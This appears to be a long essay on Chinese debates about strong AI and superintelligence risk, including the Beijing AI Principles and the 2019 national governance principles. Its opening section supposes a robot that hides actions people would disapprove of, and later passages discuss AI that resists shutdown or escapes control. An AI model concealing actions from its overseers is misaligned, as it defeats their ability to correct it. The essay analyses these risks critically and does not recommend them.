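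Zhu gave an answer of sorts in the survey's discussion of ethics. He thought a robot should infer what people value from the choices they make. His laboratory recorded which chairs visitors preferred, then calculated the forces on a sitting body to work out what makes a seat comfortable. At a closed DARPA meeting on whether robots would endanger human survival, he proposed the Chinese character for virtue, 德, as the solution. He reads the character as a crossroads, ten watching eyes and a heart, which together mean a choice made while others watch. On this reading, a robot should imagine how people would react before it acts, and go ahead only if they would react well.

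This is a proposal for alignment, though he doesn't use the word. He partly noticed a gap in it. When he explains how to infer values from behaviour, he sets aside the case of a person who deliberately misleads the observer. But the machine could also mislead people. A robot that can predict when people will disapprove can also predict what they will fail to notice, and if its only goal is to avoid disapproval, hiding an action would work as well as not taking it.

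### Zhou Zhihua's three claims and Huang Tiejun's reply

Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University is a specialist in machine learning and wrote a standard Chinese textbook on it. By strong AI he meant a machine with a mind and consciousness that acts on its own intentions. He made three separate claims about it:

- Mainstream AI research has never aimed at strong AI, and progress in existing techniques will not produce it automatically.
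- Even a researcher who wanted to build strong AI would not know which way to go.
- Even if strong AI is possible, researchers should not work on it.

The first claim was mostly true of what people published, but less true of what they discussed. 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), a transcript from a national AI conference in Beijing that May, records a panel on the road to general AI. The moderator, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked whether to continue with big-data deep learning or find another approach. The panel included Huang and the heads of industrial laboratories. Zhu Songchun was also pursuing general intelligence, though he said he could count the people working on his framework on one hand.

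Huang broadly agreed with Zhou about existing techniques. In a 2017 paper on neurocomputers, he had argued that the usual approaches suit particular abilities, such as calculation, logic or Go, but are the wrong way to reach AGI. Three years after the exchange, Bin Liu (2021), of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, defended a similar view in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*. Liu lists image classification, Go, StarCraft, poker and protein structure prediction as tasks on which AI had surpassed people. He treats weak and strong AI as different research paradigms, and asks what use weak AI is if it has no chance of becoming strong AI.

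Strong AI might still arrive without anybody aiming at it, because a technique developed for one purpose may turn out to serve many others. Language models have since become much more general through training on more and more data, a route that Zhou and Huang both distrusted, though nobody has shown that the models are conscious. The word "automatically" in Zhou's first claim therefore matters. He could be right that today's methods need some further idea and still be wrong to feel safe, because nobody knows how big a step that idea would be.

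The real technical disagreement was over the second claim. Zhou mentioned the view that even someone who could observe and copy the behaviour of the brain's cells exactly would not get intelligent behaviour out of the copy. Huang's programme depends on the opposite view. His argument in the 2017 paper runs as follows:

1. Most approaches to AI assume that engineers must understand the principle of intelligence before they can build it.
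2. How the brain produces intelligence is one of the hardest questions in science, so it is unwise to make the answer a precondition for AGI.
3. Engineers can instead build a *neurocomputer*, a machine whose components imitate neurons, synapses and the other essential parts of a biological neural network.
4. They can give it sensors and a body, let it interact with its surroundings, and train it until general intelligence develops.

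Huang called this approach "imitationalism" and said that engineers had worked this way for thousands of years. His favourite example was the aeroplane, which flew before anyone had a full theory of flight.

As in his 2015 essay, Huang relied on the idea that a copy can work even if nobody can explain it, provided that it reproduces everything relevant. But deciding what is relevant takes at least part of the theory that Huang hoped to do without. A neurocomputer that reproduced every molecule would be impossible to build, and one that left out the wrong detail might do nothing interesting. His precedent of the Wright brothers also supports the other side, because they measured the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel and found out which features of a bird mattered for flight. They left out the others, including flapping.

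If Huang's method works, it would produce a machine of human ability or better whose thinking its builders cannot explain, because they deliberately built it without first understanding how thinking works. They could inspect its parts without knowing which of them held its goals. The short cut that makes the neurocomputer attractive would therefore also make it unusually hard to control.

That difficulty would not arise if strong AI were never built, as Zhou recommended in his third claim. He wrote that serious AI researchers who really believe their efforts will succeed should not touch strong AI. Huang did not take this advice. He had been hopeful about a super brain in 2015, continued to work on brain-inspired computing, and in 2021 co-wrote the paper that surveyed the dangers of AGI and proposed countermeasures. His record implies that he favored building strong AI while studying how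 to make it safe.

### Was "should not" a safety argument?

Zhou's third claim has the form of a real safety argument, because it applies even if the first two are false and places a duty on the people who might cause the harm. It is also stricter than anything the scientists at the Shanghai forum had accepted. Wei Hui would slow or stop research only when it began to simulate human consciousness, whereas Zhou wanted researchers to avoid strong AI from the start.

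If the other two claims are right that hardly anyone is trying to build strong AI and nobody knows how, a rule against building it would change almost no laboratory's work. A member of the China Computer Federation could agree with the whole essay and continue the same research. Readers frightened by Hawking would learn that the danger came from a kind of research their own scientists did not do.

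Zhou's definition weakens the rule further because, like Wei's limit, it leaves out dangerous machines that are not conscious. The rule also gives researchers no way to judge when ordinary work has come too close to strong AI. Applying it would require a list of warning signs, such as a system that plans over long periods or improves its own design, and a body with the power to stop the work. Other countries would also have to agree to the rule, as Lin Longnian had pointed out in Shanghai.

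A ban on studying strong AI could also stop people from studying how to control it. Some of that work can be done without a dangerous machine, by reasoning about the goals of a hypothetical system or testing oversight on weak ones. But few students will choose the subject if their profession regards all of it as improper. Zhou's essay seems sincere as a warning, and it was the most explicit rejection of strong AI by a leading Chinese computer scientist in these years, but its plan included no work for safety researchers.

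The 2021 paper cited both essays, so the disagreement reached at least one group that was writing for the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

### Zhao Tingyang's near and distant worries

Philosophers were more inclined to discuss the subject. In April 2018, Zhao Tingyang, one of China's best-known living philosophers, published a long article in a Chinese philosophy journal on the "near worries" and "distant worries" of AI. ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China*, the newsletter that translated it, lists four near worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem; unemployment, where he thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology; people's growing estrangement from one another; and AI weapons.

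Zhao's distant worry is superintelligence, which he regards as an existential risk. He wrote that a change of that scale might irreversibly end humanity, or at the very least end human history. In the second case, people might survive but would no longer decide what happens.

Zhao responded by asking what would have to be true for superintelligence to be safe. One of his baseline conditions is that humanity has unlimited energy. He presumably wants to remove a cause of conflict, since people and machines would otherwise compete for energy. Listing such conditions is more useful than only answering whether to build strong AI, because others can check the conditions and add to them.

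Zhao's energy condition is hard to rely on. A powerful machine might also try to acquire land, metal or computing hardware, which would remain limited even if energy were not. It could also come into conflict with its operators over goals, even if electricity were free. And if engineers could build superintelligence before anyone had unlimited energy, Zhao's condition would amount to a call for delay, which someone would have to enforce.

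The evidence of Zhao's reach is mixed. A professor of political philosophy told ChinAI's author that Zhao was very influential in China. But the author, who translated Chinese writing on AI every week, had never heard of him until a friend passed on the essay.

### Yuan Wei and the mode of production

*Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (Yuan, 2021) cites Zhao's sentence about the end of humanity, written three years earlier, and one by Hawking as examples of a mistake. The paper applies historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces its goods shapes its politics and ideas. Yuan Wei taught in the school of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University. He published the paper in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature with money from China's national social science fund.

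He begins with an assumption he finds behind the fear of AI, that AI is a kind of human being who surpasses existing people in every ability. To test it, he asks what makes people human and answers that it is *practice*, meaning purposeful activity that changes the world. An architect, for example, has the building in mind before the work starts. People also invent things that nature would never have produced, such as trains and electric light, and they know what they are doing while they do it.

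Yuan argues that AI, which he calls "machine 2.0", has none of these capacities. An older, rule-based program carries out instructions that people wrote. A neural network appears to learn, but its algorithm determined from the start how it could learn and within what limits, so in his view it too only follows orders. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. AI also has no needs, not even an animal's need to eat and drink. Yuan concludes that it cannot practise, is not human, and can neither surpass people in every respect nor rule them.

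Yuan argues that the remaining risks must come from how people use AI, which depends first on who owns it and then on what a society values. Both depend in the end on the mode of production. Under capitalism, he expects owners to use AI to exploit workers and to put many more of them out of work than earlier machines did, because AI replaces some mental labour as well as physical labour. The rich may use AI and genetic engineering together to become a superior class. He also expects firms to sell private data. Rival capitalist states may combine AI with nuclear weapons and destroy humanity, which he takes to be the truth behind Hawking's warning.

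Under socialism, he says, the same machines would give workers free time instead of unemployment. Some dangers would remain, such as individuals using AI to attack each other, but people could control these dangers, and they would not threaten human survival. He concludes that China has an incomparable institutional advantage in avoiding the risks of AI and should take the chance to develop the technology.

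The second half of this argument makes a good deal of sense. Ownership affects who gains from automation, and a safe machine is still a threat if its owner is reckless. Zhao's complaint about Marx and high technology does not answer these points. But by Yuan's own reasoning, capitalist states would go on building AI weapons whatever China did, and a nuclear war between them would harm a socialist country too. China's institutions could remove that risk only if the rest of the world also adopted them.

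Yuan also leaves out accidents, because he divides all risk between a machine that wants to rule and people who misuse an obedient one. If an AI system can fail because its designers gave it the wrong goal or misunderstood how it worked, public ownership may change their incentives but will not correct their mistakes. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, belonged to a socialist state and earned no profit for shareholders.

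That division rests on his definition of practice, which other philosophers did not share. Cheng (2019), in *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, had argued in the same journal that people must define humans by function rather than essence to distinguish a machine that is a tool from a robot that is a subject. For safety, too, a machine's abilities matter more than whether it practises in Marx's sense.

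Yuan also treated the limits of existing systems as permanent. After ChatGPT's release, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun argued in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that none of the several AI bottlenecks they examined was insoluble in principle. They drew on the idea that the same mental state can exist in different materials, which would allow a machine to be conscious.

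### Research and application

Chen Xiaoping, who directed the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, also blamed society for AI's dangers, but he did not think that socialism had removed them. He spoke at a forum that the Berggruen Research Center held in June 2021 with the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the centre's *Ethics in Digital Governance* reports his remarks. Chen said that AI's effects on people do not depend on AI alone. He blamed a commercial system of innovation that neglects needs that offer little profit, such as care for the old. He said that countries all over the world use this system, and he made no exception for China.

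At the same forum, Zhu Jing, a philosopher at Xiamen University, said that the public imagines AI as too human. He suggested that this habit may have the same psychological roots as religion and the appeal of conspiracy theories. The habit may explain why films about robot rebellions are popular, but Zhu's point does not address the concern, shared by Zhao and others, that a machine could cause trouble because its goals might be unlike ours.

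Chen also took a position on research that is hard to reconcile with Zhou's. He held that technological research is usually neutral in value, that applications are not, and that regulators should treat the two differently. On that principle, nobody would have grounds to stop scientists from studying strong AI. Chen counted the study of learning algorithms as research, but he classed product development and networks trained to provide a service as applications. Huang's design for a neurocomputer would then be neutral, but training one for use would not. It is sensible for rules to begin at training if a machine might become dangerous at that stage, but they would have to apply inside the laboratory, before there was any product to inspect.

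## The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019

Until 2019 the Chinese debate about strong AI was mostly between individuals. In May of that year, some of China's leading research institutions endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, a code of ethics that calls for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The last of its 15 principles covers this subject in two sentences.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the principles. According to the British innovation foundation Nesta, the heads of Baidu and Tencent had already submitted proposals for AI ethics rules that March, during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body.

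The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. The Chinese title, 人工智能北京共识, means "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence". The English version lists the bodies that endorsed the text the same day: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Institute of Computing Technology, and an industry alliance called AITISA.

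The *Beijing AI Principles* were launched on Saturday, 25 May 2019, according to *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), which the state news agency Xinhua ran the next day. Many accounts give the date as 28 May, which can't be right because Xinhua had already reported the launch. Most likely, the English text went online three days after the ceremony, and foreign readers took the date from the web page or from one another. The German data-protection journal Datenschutz und Datensicherheit reprinted the principles that October with an opening sentence almost identical to one by the technology news site TechNode, and both give 28 May. China Daily (2019) carried Xinhua's story on a page dated 28 May, but kept the 25th in the text.

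It is unclear whether Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent individually endorsed the principles. TechNode counts them among the endorsers, while Xinhua mentions only an industry league "involving firms like" these three. Some of the league's members may not have read the document it endorsed.

The state's role was indirect. BAAI had the backing of the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government, as MIT Technology Review reported, and TechNode wrote that the ministry had very likely approved the text. But the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed it.

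### The fifteen principles

Seven of the principles cover research and development. AI should do good, serve humanity and include people developers tend to neglect. Developers should consider the consequences of their products, control risks, and make systems fair, transparent and easy to audit. They should also share open platforms, so that nobody monopolises the data. The three principles on use cover competent operation, informed consent and training. The five on governance cover jobs, cooperation, adaptable rules, detailed guidelines for particular fields and long-term planning.

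Most of the principles could have come from any large technology company. The principle on jobs calls for a "cautious attitude" towards promoting applications that may have huge effects on employment. The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages research on the risks of superintelligence but doesn't call for caution about building one. Read literally, the code places a laboratory that wants to build a superintelligence under only the general duties that apply to all AI research.

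### "Long-term Planning", phrase by phrase

The principle says that "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence "should be encouraged", and that "strategic designs should be considered" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

Neither sentence says who should act, although other principles do. "Be Responsible" names researchers and developers, and "Use Wisely and Properly" names users. The only clue here is the heading, governance, which could refer to ministries, universities, companies or professional associations. Chinese grammar may partly explain the omission. Chinese policy documents often begin a sentence with "encourage" (鼓励) and no subject, which English translators tend to render in the passive. The missing subject therefore isn't good evidence of evasion, but it leaves nobody in particular responsible for doing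 what the sentences recommend.

The translation doesn't seem to obscure anything else important. In June 2019, the blogger greentfrapp worked from the Chinese text for *Beijing's AI Principles* and found no significant difference between the two versions apart from some mistranslations. The English wording also varies slightly. BAAI's preamble has "community of common destiny" and the German reprint has "human community with a shared future", but both translate the same slogan from Xi Jinping's foreign policy.

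"Continuous research" is the most useful phrase in the clause because it implies work that goes on as the technology changes, not a single report or conference. "Potential risks" is much weaker. A scientist who thought strong AI was a distant fantasy could comfortably endorse that phrase, and so could an enthusiast such as Huang Tiejun. It does not support Zhou Zhihua's case against building strong AI.

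The code doesn't define "strategic designs", which is awkward English. Zeng had used almost the same phrase a few months earlier to mean planning that allows people to prepare for risks in advance, and he probably meant the same here. If so, the clause partly resembles Jiang Xiaoyuan's argument that people must solve the control problem before strong AI exists. A design that keeps AI "always" beneficial would have to keep working after the machines became more capable than their designers. That stated aim is very demanding, but the code only calls for such designs to be "considered".

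*Augmented intelligence* (增强智能) is the odd item in the list because it usually means technology that helps people think and leaves them in charge. IBM, for example, preferred the idea because it did not expect its systems to become conscious or act independently. Zeng doesn't explain why he put it next to AGI and superintelligence. The three may form a series from near to far, starting with people helped by machines, then machines as able as people, then machines far beyond them. Or he may have included the phrase because it was familiar from official policy. The 2017 plan lists "hybrid augmented intelligence" (混合增强智能) among its research priorities.

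Augmented intelligence has its own dangers, since a small group with much better machine assistance could dominate everyone else, as Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun had feared. But including augmented intelligence in the list makes the clause easier to satisfy. An institution that studied the risks of decision-support software for doctors could say it was following part of the principle, even if it never looked at AGI.

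The clause doesn't mention loss of control, an intelligence explosion, human extinction or any other danger, so a reader who didn't already know the arguments couldn't tell from it why these systems need special study. It also sets no duties, budget or deadline, and creates no body to do the research. The rest of the code is soft law too, but "Informed-consent" at least includes a provision for mechanisms that let people withdraw their data, and an auditor could check whether a company has one.

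### Control, races and the timing of rules

Two other principles bear on AGI without mentioning it. One of them, "Control Risks", calls for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. "Controllability" appears in a list of engineering properties, so it most likely has its ordinary meaning rather than referring to independence from foreign suppliers. The English version also translates *anquan* as security for data, safety and security for the system, and safety for the surroundings.

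"Control Risks" and "Long-term Planning" together would make a reasonable research programme on how to keep AGI controllable, but the code never connects them. A team could follow "Control Risks" just by making a face-recognition system more reliable.

The principle on cooperation calls for a worldwide system of AI governance to avoid a "malicious AI race". "Malicious" is a strange word here, because two laboratories with good intentions can still end up in a dangerous race if each cuts its safety testing for fear that the other will finish first. The Chinese original may simply mean a cut-throat race, since 恶意竞争 (literally "malicious competition") is a stock expression for cut-throat competition between firms.

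Zeng's later writing suggests that he was thinking mainly about countries. Zeng (2021) criticises governments that worry about losing their lead in AI, or that mistake its development for a zero-sum game. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't address the safety shortcuts that rivalry encourages, or Lin Longnian's objection that other countries would carry on regardless. The code proposes sharing experience of governance, which would help countries that already wanted to slow down together but would not stop one that wanted to win.

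The principle on adaptation fits badly with the long-term clause. Under it, governance measures should "match" the state of AI's development, partly to avoid hindering proper use. This is sensible for technology whose faults show up gradually, but such rules would come too late if an AI system could become uncontrollable soon after reaching human level. A drafter who had worked through that case would probably have made an exception for AGI.

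### Zeng's comparison of 27 codes

The best-documented forerunner of the clause is Zeng's own work. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, December 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world: thirteen from academia and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from industry. A research centre under the science ministry paid for the study as part of a project on the social ethics of AI.

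The authors chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and accountability. They used word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, to find related terms, then checked each set of principles for the keywords and related terms. One topic was AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), with the keywords "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". Most of the 27 sets did not cover it.

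This method is rough. A set counted as covering a topic if it used a keyword even once, including to dismiss the idea. A code that included a warning about self-improving machines but used none of the keywords might count as omitting the topic. Still, even a rough count shows that most codes left the subject out, and the authors had noticed this early.

They drew three recommendations from the comparison:

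- Academia and industry should pay more attention to safety, which many AI companies had not taken seriously.
- Codes should include "long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI", so that people can prepare for potential risks in advance.
- Principles should aim at harmony between people and future AI, which the authors describe as "cognitive living systems", and not only at human benefit.

The Beijing AI Principles, issued five months after the 2018 recommendation, include a principle called "Long-term Planning" that calls for "strategic designs" and mentions "potential risks". All three expressions also appear in the recommendation, and the same person led both projects. No drafting record shows that he reused the wording, but he very probably did.

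The third recommendation also seems to have survived in the principle on cooperation, which ends with the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later set of slides by Zeng, treats that phrase as another name for harmony, including harmony between humans and AI, and traces it to Confucian thought.

### The link to Asilomar

The connection to the 2017 Asilomar principles is weaker. Zeng certainly knew them, because they come first in his list of 27 and his paper cites them on avoiding races and on being wary of self-improving AI. The Asilomar principles also end with a group on longer-term issues, as the Beijing code ends with "Long-term Planning". But the 27 also include OpenAI's charter of April 2018, in which OpenAI worried that companies might race towards AGI without leaving time for safety. Either text could have suggested the race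 clause, or Zeng could have arrived at it himself.

The wording at Asilomar was also much stronger. The *Asilomar AI Principles* name catastrophic and existential risks, say that planning must be in proportion to them, and call for strict control of AI that improves or copies itself. In the bilingual copy that Shanghai Jiao Tong University put online, the second of the 23 principles says that investment in AI should come with money for research on its beneficial use, and the Chinese version of the first translates "undirected" intelligence as intelligence that humans do not control.

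If Zeng did use Asilomar as a model, he or his colleagues took out almost everything that might alarm a reader. They may have done this to win endorsements or because Zeng preferred to talk about harmony, but the record doesn't show which.

### The OECD and EU texts

TechNode compared the Beijing principles favourably with those that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had released on 22 May. It called the OECD's text bland and noted that the Beijing principles "even acknowledges" the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The OECD principles do not mention either.

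The comparison with Europe is closer. The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April. The guidelines mention AGI and superintelligence only in a footnote to a short passage on possible longer-term concerns, and the footnote adds that many people find such concerns unrealistic. The passage recommends regular assessments because the effects, though uncertain, could be very large.

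Of the three texts, only the Beijing code names AGI and superintelligence in one of its principles. The continuous research it calls for is not very different from the regular assessments in the European guidelines. The placement of these terms is weak evidence that China was far ahead of Europe on this question.

### What readers noticed in 2019

Foreign coverage was mostly about whether China meant what the code said about privacy and freedom. MIT Technology Review thought the code might signal that Beijing was willing to rethink how it used AI, and found it remarkably similar to Western codes. The law firm CMS, in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), agreed that it was consistent with them. TechNode believed the drafters had written in good faith but found the document hard to take seriously, given the mass surveillance of ethnic minorities and the 1,100 facial-recognition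 cameras that Alibaba's city system had just brought to Shanghai.

Coverage of the Beijing AI Principles paid little attention to superintelligence. TechNode gave the subject half a sentence. The trade site Packt summarised the long-term planning clause, but wrote that constant research "will make AI always beneficial", presenting an aim as a prediction. Greentfrapp's notes on the Chinese text list "Long-term planning" without comment and omit "Control Risks". Xinhua's story, which probably reached more people than any of these, covers human values, privacy, diversity and jobs, but doesn't mention AGI.

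Researchers working on AI safety abroad were the people most likely to care about the clause, and some of them heard of the code. *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new work for that community, included Xinhua's report. One reader's comment appears under *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum LessWrong. The comment points out that "Beijing" in the headline meant the group of institutes and companies that signed the code, not the national government. It does not address what the code said about AGI.

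TechNode also quoted a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, as saying that the world had enough AI principles and needed to get into the details.

### Whether research followed

There is little sign that the clause led to research before 2023. Liu and colleagues still complained of neglect in their 2021 paper on AGI, although researchers had had two years to respond to the call for continuous research.

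*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), a survey in the journal Engineering, reports that Chinese governments, companies and research organisations had published guidelines and launched projects on governance technology, with the long-term goal of keeping AI beneficial to society. Almost any work on privacy or fairness would fit that goal. In June 2019, the national expert committee, on which Zeng sat, called for research on the future risks of "increasingly advanced AI" (translation by DigiChina, 2019), but did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

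A lack of trained people was one obstacle. When the committee's text came out, Zeng told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of what they built. He wanted more education for developers and the public. Encouraging research in a code won't produce researchers in a field that has few, unless someone also pays for posts and students.

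The Beijing code asked for more detailed guidelines in particular fields. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) later published *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a further set of "Beijing Principles" on protecting children and respecting their rights, but nothing comparable appeared for AGI. In slides that the German Ethics Council put online, Zeng (2020), the code's lead drafter, counted 76 sets of AI principles. He placed the Beijing code under AI for sustainable development, separate from a heading for "Beneficial AI/AGI", so he did not present it as mainly a document about AGI.

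Zeng kept working on the subject, and a survey of attitudes to strong AI that he ran with Kang Sun is probably the closest to the research the clause asked for. He also remained interested in harmony. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, treats AGI and superintelligence as kinds of intelligent life whose needs a future society will have to meet. This approach is very different from research on how to control them, and it makes control harder, because people who have obligations to a machine have a reason not to switch it off.

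Zeng's later positions seem to address the clause more directly. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding director of a Center for Long-term AI, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and director of a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people. According to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the Institute of Automation leads that laboratory and Peking University takes part. Both had endorsed the code in 2019. In a 2026 China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development*, Zeng discusses why safety should come first in developing superintelligence.

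This shows that Zeng's interest lasted, but not that the clause caused any of the work. The university's account of the laboratory doesn't trace it to the 2019 code. "Superalignment" became a common term only in 2023, when OpenAI gave the name to a research team, so the laboratory was probably influenced more by what happened after ChatGPT than by the 2019 clause.

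## The national expert committee's principles and norms, 2019 to 2021

On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the launch of the Beijing AI Principles, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for governing AI. In September 2021 it published a longer set of ethical norms. These two documents were the closest the Chinese government came to an official position on controlling advanced AI before ChatGPT. Analysts have since drawn large conclusions from two or three sentences in them.

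### The 2017 plan

The State Council's plan of July 2017 mostly concerns industry and research. Its main target, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council also wanted the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it wanted initial laws and the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security.

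In the opening part of the plan, the State Council lists problems that AI may cause: changes in employment, disruption of legal and social theories, violations of privacy and challenges to international relations. It calls for "forward-looking prevention" and for AI development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". A later passage on supervision gives priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan does not mention machines that people could no longer stop.

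The plan names "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a major problem that all countries share and that China should study. In Marxist theory, alienation happens when something people have made becomes a power over them, so the phrase might refer to robots escaping their makers' control. It could also refer to ordinary factory robots that set the pace at which people have to work. The drafters didn't explain which they meant, and they mentioned the phrase only in passing in a very long document.

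The research goals in the same plan are much bolder. The State Council wanted work on "hybrid and enhanced intelligence", which combines people and machines, to achieve learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wanted breakthroughs in autonomous learning and in brain-inspired computing, Huang Tiejun's field. The passages on risk don't refer to these goals, so the State Council called for work on machines that might exceed human intelligence without asking anyone to study how to control them.

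The plan also created an advisory committee on AI strategy, which Gao Wen joined, and an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan. The office later set up the expert committee.

### Two lectures in October 2018

In autumn 2018, two scientists lectured to China's leaders about AI within about a week of each other. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. CCAS India's *CHINA-INTERNAL* places his lecture after the committee's regular session on 26 October. Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo on 31 October.

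In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) divided opinion about AI into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". The devil camp believed that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and might trigger a third world war. Later in the lecture, Tan said it was a common mistake to believe that AI had reached the level of a five-year-old child and was about to surpass human intelligence completely, or that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans. He said such misconceptions would harm the development of AI. He also criticised people who expected general intelligence very soon.

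As evidence, he cited the gap between specialised and general systems. Speech recognisers, for example, had an error rate of 5.1%, which he said was as good as a professional stenographer's. But he said that AI systems had IQ and no EQ, that they were still very weak at abstraction and reasoning, and that general AI was only in its starting phase.

This was a reasonable description of AI in 2018, and it gave legislators good grounds to doubt that a takeover was close. But in the same lecture Tan called all-round human-level intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of AI and described the step from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend. If he was right about the trend, the legislators also needed to know whether people would still be in control once AI became general. Tan listed "loss of control over security" among AI's possible social problems, but his examples were legal personhood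 for robots, privacy, bias, traffic rules for driverless cars and the ethics of brain implants. He objected to the 30-year date and to the takeover in the same sentence, so a listener could easily have concluded that both were nonsense.

What Gao told the Politburo is unknown. Xinhua's account, which DigiChina translated, mentions only that he explained the subject and gave his opinions and suggestions. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI, but that doesn't show that he raised them in 2018. The session mattered because the Politburo holds one only about every six weeks, on a single subject, and because these sessions also send signals to lower officials. Translators at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that the next session on AI was not until April 2025.

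Xi Jinping spoke mostly about the need for China to gain the initiative in global competition and keep core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He turned to risk late in the speech, in a passage about public services and social governance. There he called for analyzing and preventing potential risks, protecting the people's interests and national security, and ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable".

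The State Council used this formula 15 months before Xi did, though later officials repeated it so often that it can be mistaken for Xi's own response to the dangers of AI. The State Council used it alongside concerns about jobs and privacy, and Xi used it alongside national security. In neither case is "controllable" visibly connected to a machine that resists its operators.

### Xue Lan's committee

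The committee began work in early 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates its creation to February. DigiChina gives March, citing the committee's chairman, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. According to the Chinese notice that accompanied the principles, the office set up the committee to strengthen research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems and to promote global governance. Xue said its task was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation.

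DigiChina lists seven members. Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi had already written about machines more capable than people. The other academics were Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. Zhou Bowen came from the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi from Megvii, a facial-recognition company.

Huang and Zeng took part, so the committee could certainly have discussed AGI. Xue and Zhou have also spoken about severe AI risks since ChatGPT's release, but their later views are poor evidence of what they thought in 2019. The committee also had more immediate problems. Megvii's own products raised questions about privacy and surveillance, and China had no general law on personal data at the time.

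The committee's main job that year was to draft the principles. According to its notice, it called for suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and consulted more widely. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The committee claimed that the result reflected broad consensus. A text that has to satisfy computer scientists, lawyers, companies and a ministry usually loses its most disputed wording.

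### "More advanced AI"

The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance". Most concern products that already existed in 2019. They call for less bias in data and algorithms, ways to withdraw consent to the use of personal data, and open competition instead of monopolies. The fifth principle is that developers should keep making their systems more transparent, reliable and controllable, and gradually make it possible to audit and supervise them.

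The eighth principle, agile governance, is about finding and resolving risks in time as AI develops. In DigiChina's translation, its last sentence is a call to continue to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and to "ensure that AI always moves in a direction that is beneficial to society".

In the Chinese text, "future" describes the AI rather than the risks. The phrase is "future, more advanced AI" (未来更高级人工智能), so the committee evidently had in mind systems that did not exist yet. The Chinese also says this AI must benefit humanity (人类), where the translation has "society". China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an English version in state media, has "higher level of AI in the future", which is clumsy but closer to the original.

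The sentence closely resembles the long-term clause of the Beijing AI Principles. Both call for continuous research on potential risks and aim for AI that always benefits people. Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing clause and sat on the national committee, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. But the national text does not contain the words "AGI" or "superintelligence". "More advanced AI" could mean a superintelligence or a slightly better speech recogniser, so a ministry could follow the principle by studying only the latter.

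There is no public drafting record to explain the difference. Officials may have found the terms too speculative, especially after lectures like Tan's. The members may also have wanted wording that would not go out of date. The phrase "more advanced AI" lets researchers study a system's risks without first deciding whether it is AGI, but it does not specify which risks to look for.

The sentence in the national principles is firmer than the Beijing clause in one way, because it is an instruction and the preamble addresses every party involved in developing AI. However, each party can easily ignore the instruction because it is addressed to all of them.

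Readers often confuse the Beijing AI Principles with the national principles because they appeared within a month of each other, Zeng was involved in both, and journalists commonly use "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government. BAAI and its partners issued the Beijing AI Principles, while the science ministry's committee issued the national principles. The 2019 call for research on superintelligence appeared in the Beijing AI Principles, so it is a mistake to attribute it to the Chinese government.

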